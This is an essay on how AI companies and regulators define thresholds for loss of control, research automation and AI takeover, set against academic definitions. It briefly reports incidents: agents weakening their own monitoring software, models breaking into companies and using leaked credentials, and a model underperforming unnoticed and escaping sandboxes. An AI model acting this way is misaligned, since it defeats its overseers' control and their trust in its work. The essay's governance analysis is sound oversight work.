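Anthropic promises to describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in a Risk Report every three to six months, and to say there whether it thinks it has crossed the relevant thresholds. It does not list tests in advance that would settle whether it has crossed this one. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their AI will not commit such sabotage, perhaps by showing that the AI lacks the ability or by restricting and monitoring its work. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led about a quarter of the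 company's research in August 2026, so the part of the threshold about reliance looks largely met. It is harder to establish whether Claude could sabotage that work without anyone noticing.

### Measuring the speed of research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and they define it quite differently.

| Company | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Very strong security recommended for the whole industry, and a formal safety argument before release or high-risk internal use |
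| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic | AI can replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and looks likely to accelerate further | A strong safety argument recommended for the industry, and delay under the two conditions |

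Google DeepMind also has an earlier critical level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress. If AI doubled the speed of a company's progress, that might meet this earlier level, depending on what "substantially" means. It could also meet Anthropic's threshold if the trend pointed to still faster progress. It would be far below the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's definition, which is closer to Cotra's crunch time.

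METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which makes this more than hypothetical. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. Anthropic also compares its progress with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other difficulties slow it by as much, for example if AI doubles the pace and a shortage of good ideas halves it.

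The exclusion exists because the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. But a company in that position could already depend on AI for most of its research, which matters to anyone worried about sabotage. A company can also reword its own threshold as its models approach it, which is uncomfortable even if each change is reasonable.

### Loss of control in public rules

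The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control as a systemic risk that signatories must assess and mitigate. The code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in their playbook on loss of control, *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, that this loss is not necessarily permanent. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, counts only cases with no clear path to regaining control. If a model hid copies of itself for a week before engineers found and deleted them all, that could be loss of control under the code's definition but not under the report's.

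The code has changed what companies write down. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European rules and a California law, includes risk tiers for loss of control. In the company's older framework, the related abilities are only research categories.

American lawmakers have defined loss of control in other ways. California lists it among the critical safety incidents that developers must identify, respond to and report, so its rule takes effect after something has gone wrong. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes in its definition any scenario in which an AI "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". The two OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring software in 2026 would seem to qualify, although nobody lost the ability to stop them. Under a definition that broad, officials would receive many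 reports and might start to ignore them, which is one of the dangers Stix and colleagues warn about.

### A limit on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed a trigger that does not depend on testing the finished AI. The proposal concerns long-term planning agents, AI systems built to choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. A capable enough agent would have a reason to stop people interfering with its goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that testing such an agent would be either dangerous or uninformative, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it ended.

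Under one proposal, governments would not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Regulators would list dangerous abilities, such as high-level persuasion and hacking, and estimate the resources needed to build a long-term planning agent that had them. They would treat any such agent built with that many resources as dangerous. They would also control the ingredients, including large models that a developer could turn into such an agent with few additional resources.

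This comes close to Carlsmith's definition. It keeps planning as a condition and uses resources such as computing power as a rough substitute for measuring advanced capability. Its great advantage is that a regulator can count chips before training starts and a model cannot fake the count. Since 2024, evidence that models recognise tests, and that Astra can underperform unnoticed, has strengthened the case for this approach.

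A limit on resources goes out of date, however. If better methods cut the computing power needed to build the same AI to a third each year, a limit that was right in 2024 would be nine times too high by 2026. Regulators would have to keep lowering it until it covered many harmless projects. It is also unclear which of today's systems count as long-term planners. Coding agents pursue goals over hours or days, but Cohen and colleagues were worried about much longer periods. A developer could gradually extend an agent's tasks without ever deciding to build a long-term planner.

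### Limiting what people give to AI

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research would act before anyone has worked out which abilities are dangerous. They think researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, so they focus on the factors in their playbook that are external to the model: its deployment context, its permissions, and its affordances (the ways it can affect the world).

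The operators of an AI that handles email for a power company, for example, would first ask whether the setting is high-stakes and whether an error could spread to connected systems. They would then ask whether the AI needs a web connection, and list everything a connection would allow it to do. If it needs one, they would grant the narrowest permission that lets it do its job, perhaps to read one mailbox and draft replies for a person to send. They would also plan for a future AI that might talk a poorly informed employee into giving it more access.

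Stix and colleagues pair this with three degrees of loss of control, derived by scoring 12 published scenarios for severity and for how hard the harm would be to stop. "Deviation" causes too little harm for the US government to treat it as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They leave the gradual disempowerment of people out of their study because it is so uncertain. That is a substantial omission, since the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe consists largely of people granting permissions that each seem sensible.

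The 2026 incidents support the emphasis on affordances, since Claude models could not have broken into real companies without the internet access they had by mistake, whatever their abilities. OpenAI's main response to Astra was to isolate the model's workspaces, restrict its network access and reduce standing privileges. So even when an ability triggers the response, the response is largely to limit affordances and permissions.

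But a capable AI can obtain affordances that nobody gave it, as Mythos 5 did when it used leaked credentials. Astra can break out of a browser's protections. OpenAI's framework warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. A company can rely on restrictions only while it knows they hold, which requires measuring the model's abilities. Restrictions also do little against someone who downloads a freely available model and removes them.

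Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, giving it more access in more important settings, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause loss of control. Misalignment or a malfunction could then trigger it, so solving alignment would not remove the danger completely. They think society would have to prevent loss of control indefinitely through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. This state resembles Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition, but his concerns AIs that choose to seize power, while theirs also covers accidents.

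The danger thresholds that companies and governments use work best alongside a measure of ability. Operators can use them to decide what to do now, which none of the academic milestones allows, but the thresholds don't help governments predict when restrictions will no longer be enough.

### How the thresholds compare with the academic definitions

| Threshold | Nearest academic idea | What kind of marker it is |
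|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's stealth and situational awareness | Strategic awareness | Roughly necessary for an AI to escape control in secret |
| OpenAI's long-range autonomy | Agentic planning | Roughly necessary for a takeover without human direction |
| OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity | Advanced capability | Neither necessary nor sufficient, since hacking is one route among several |
| Anthropic's misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Point of no return | Roughly necessary for a catastrophe that begins with sabotage |
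| Automated AI research, at all three companies | Crunch time and research parity | Neither necessary nor sufficient, but easier to measure |
| Cohen and colleagues' limit on resources | Agentic planning with advanced capability | Intended to catch every dangerous planner, but measures what went into it |

Crossing any one of these thresholds does not guarantee that AI could take over. That is sensible, because a rule that took effect only once a takeover was certainly possible would come too late to help. A company needs a threshold that AI must cross before it becomes dangerous, early enough to leave time to respond, and it has to accept some false alarms.

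However, the companies have moved away from the necessary markers that are hardest to measure. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for AI that can replicate and sustain itself to a checkpoint that only prompts further evaluation, having decided that the levels it first chose did not require stronger safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI moved a similar ability out of its measured categories and made self-improvement its own measured category. Anthropic says it tests for AI research ability first because AI research probably suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess than research in other fields.

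Automated research is a reasonable threshold because it could quickly bring on the other dangers, but the companies could still miss a danger that arose in another way. For example, an AI that was superb at persuasion but poor at research could threaten people without meeting the threshold. The threshold would also capture some AIs that couldn't threaten anyone, such as Cotra's research "savants".

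The thresholds also differ on Greenblatt's other route to takeover, in which a small group of people seizes power with the help of an obedient AI. Anthropic recommends that a company that has automated AI research have controls strong enough to stop even its chief executive from using the AI to cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary precautions, such as background checks and access limits, enough for now against employees who might misuse its models.
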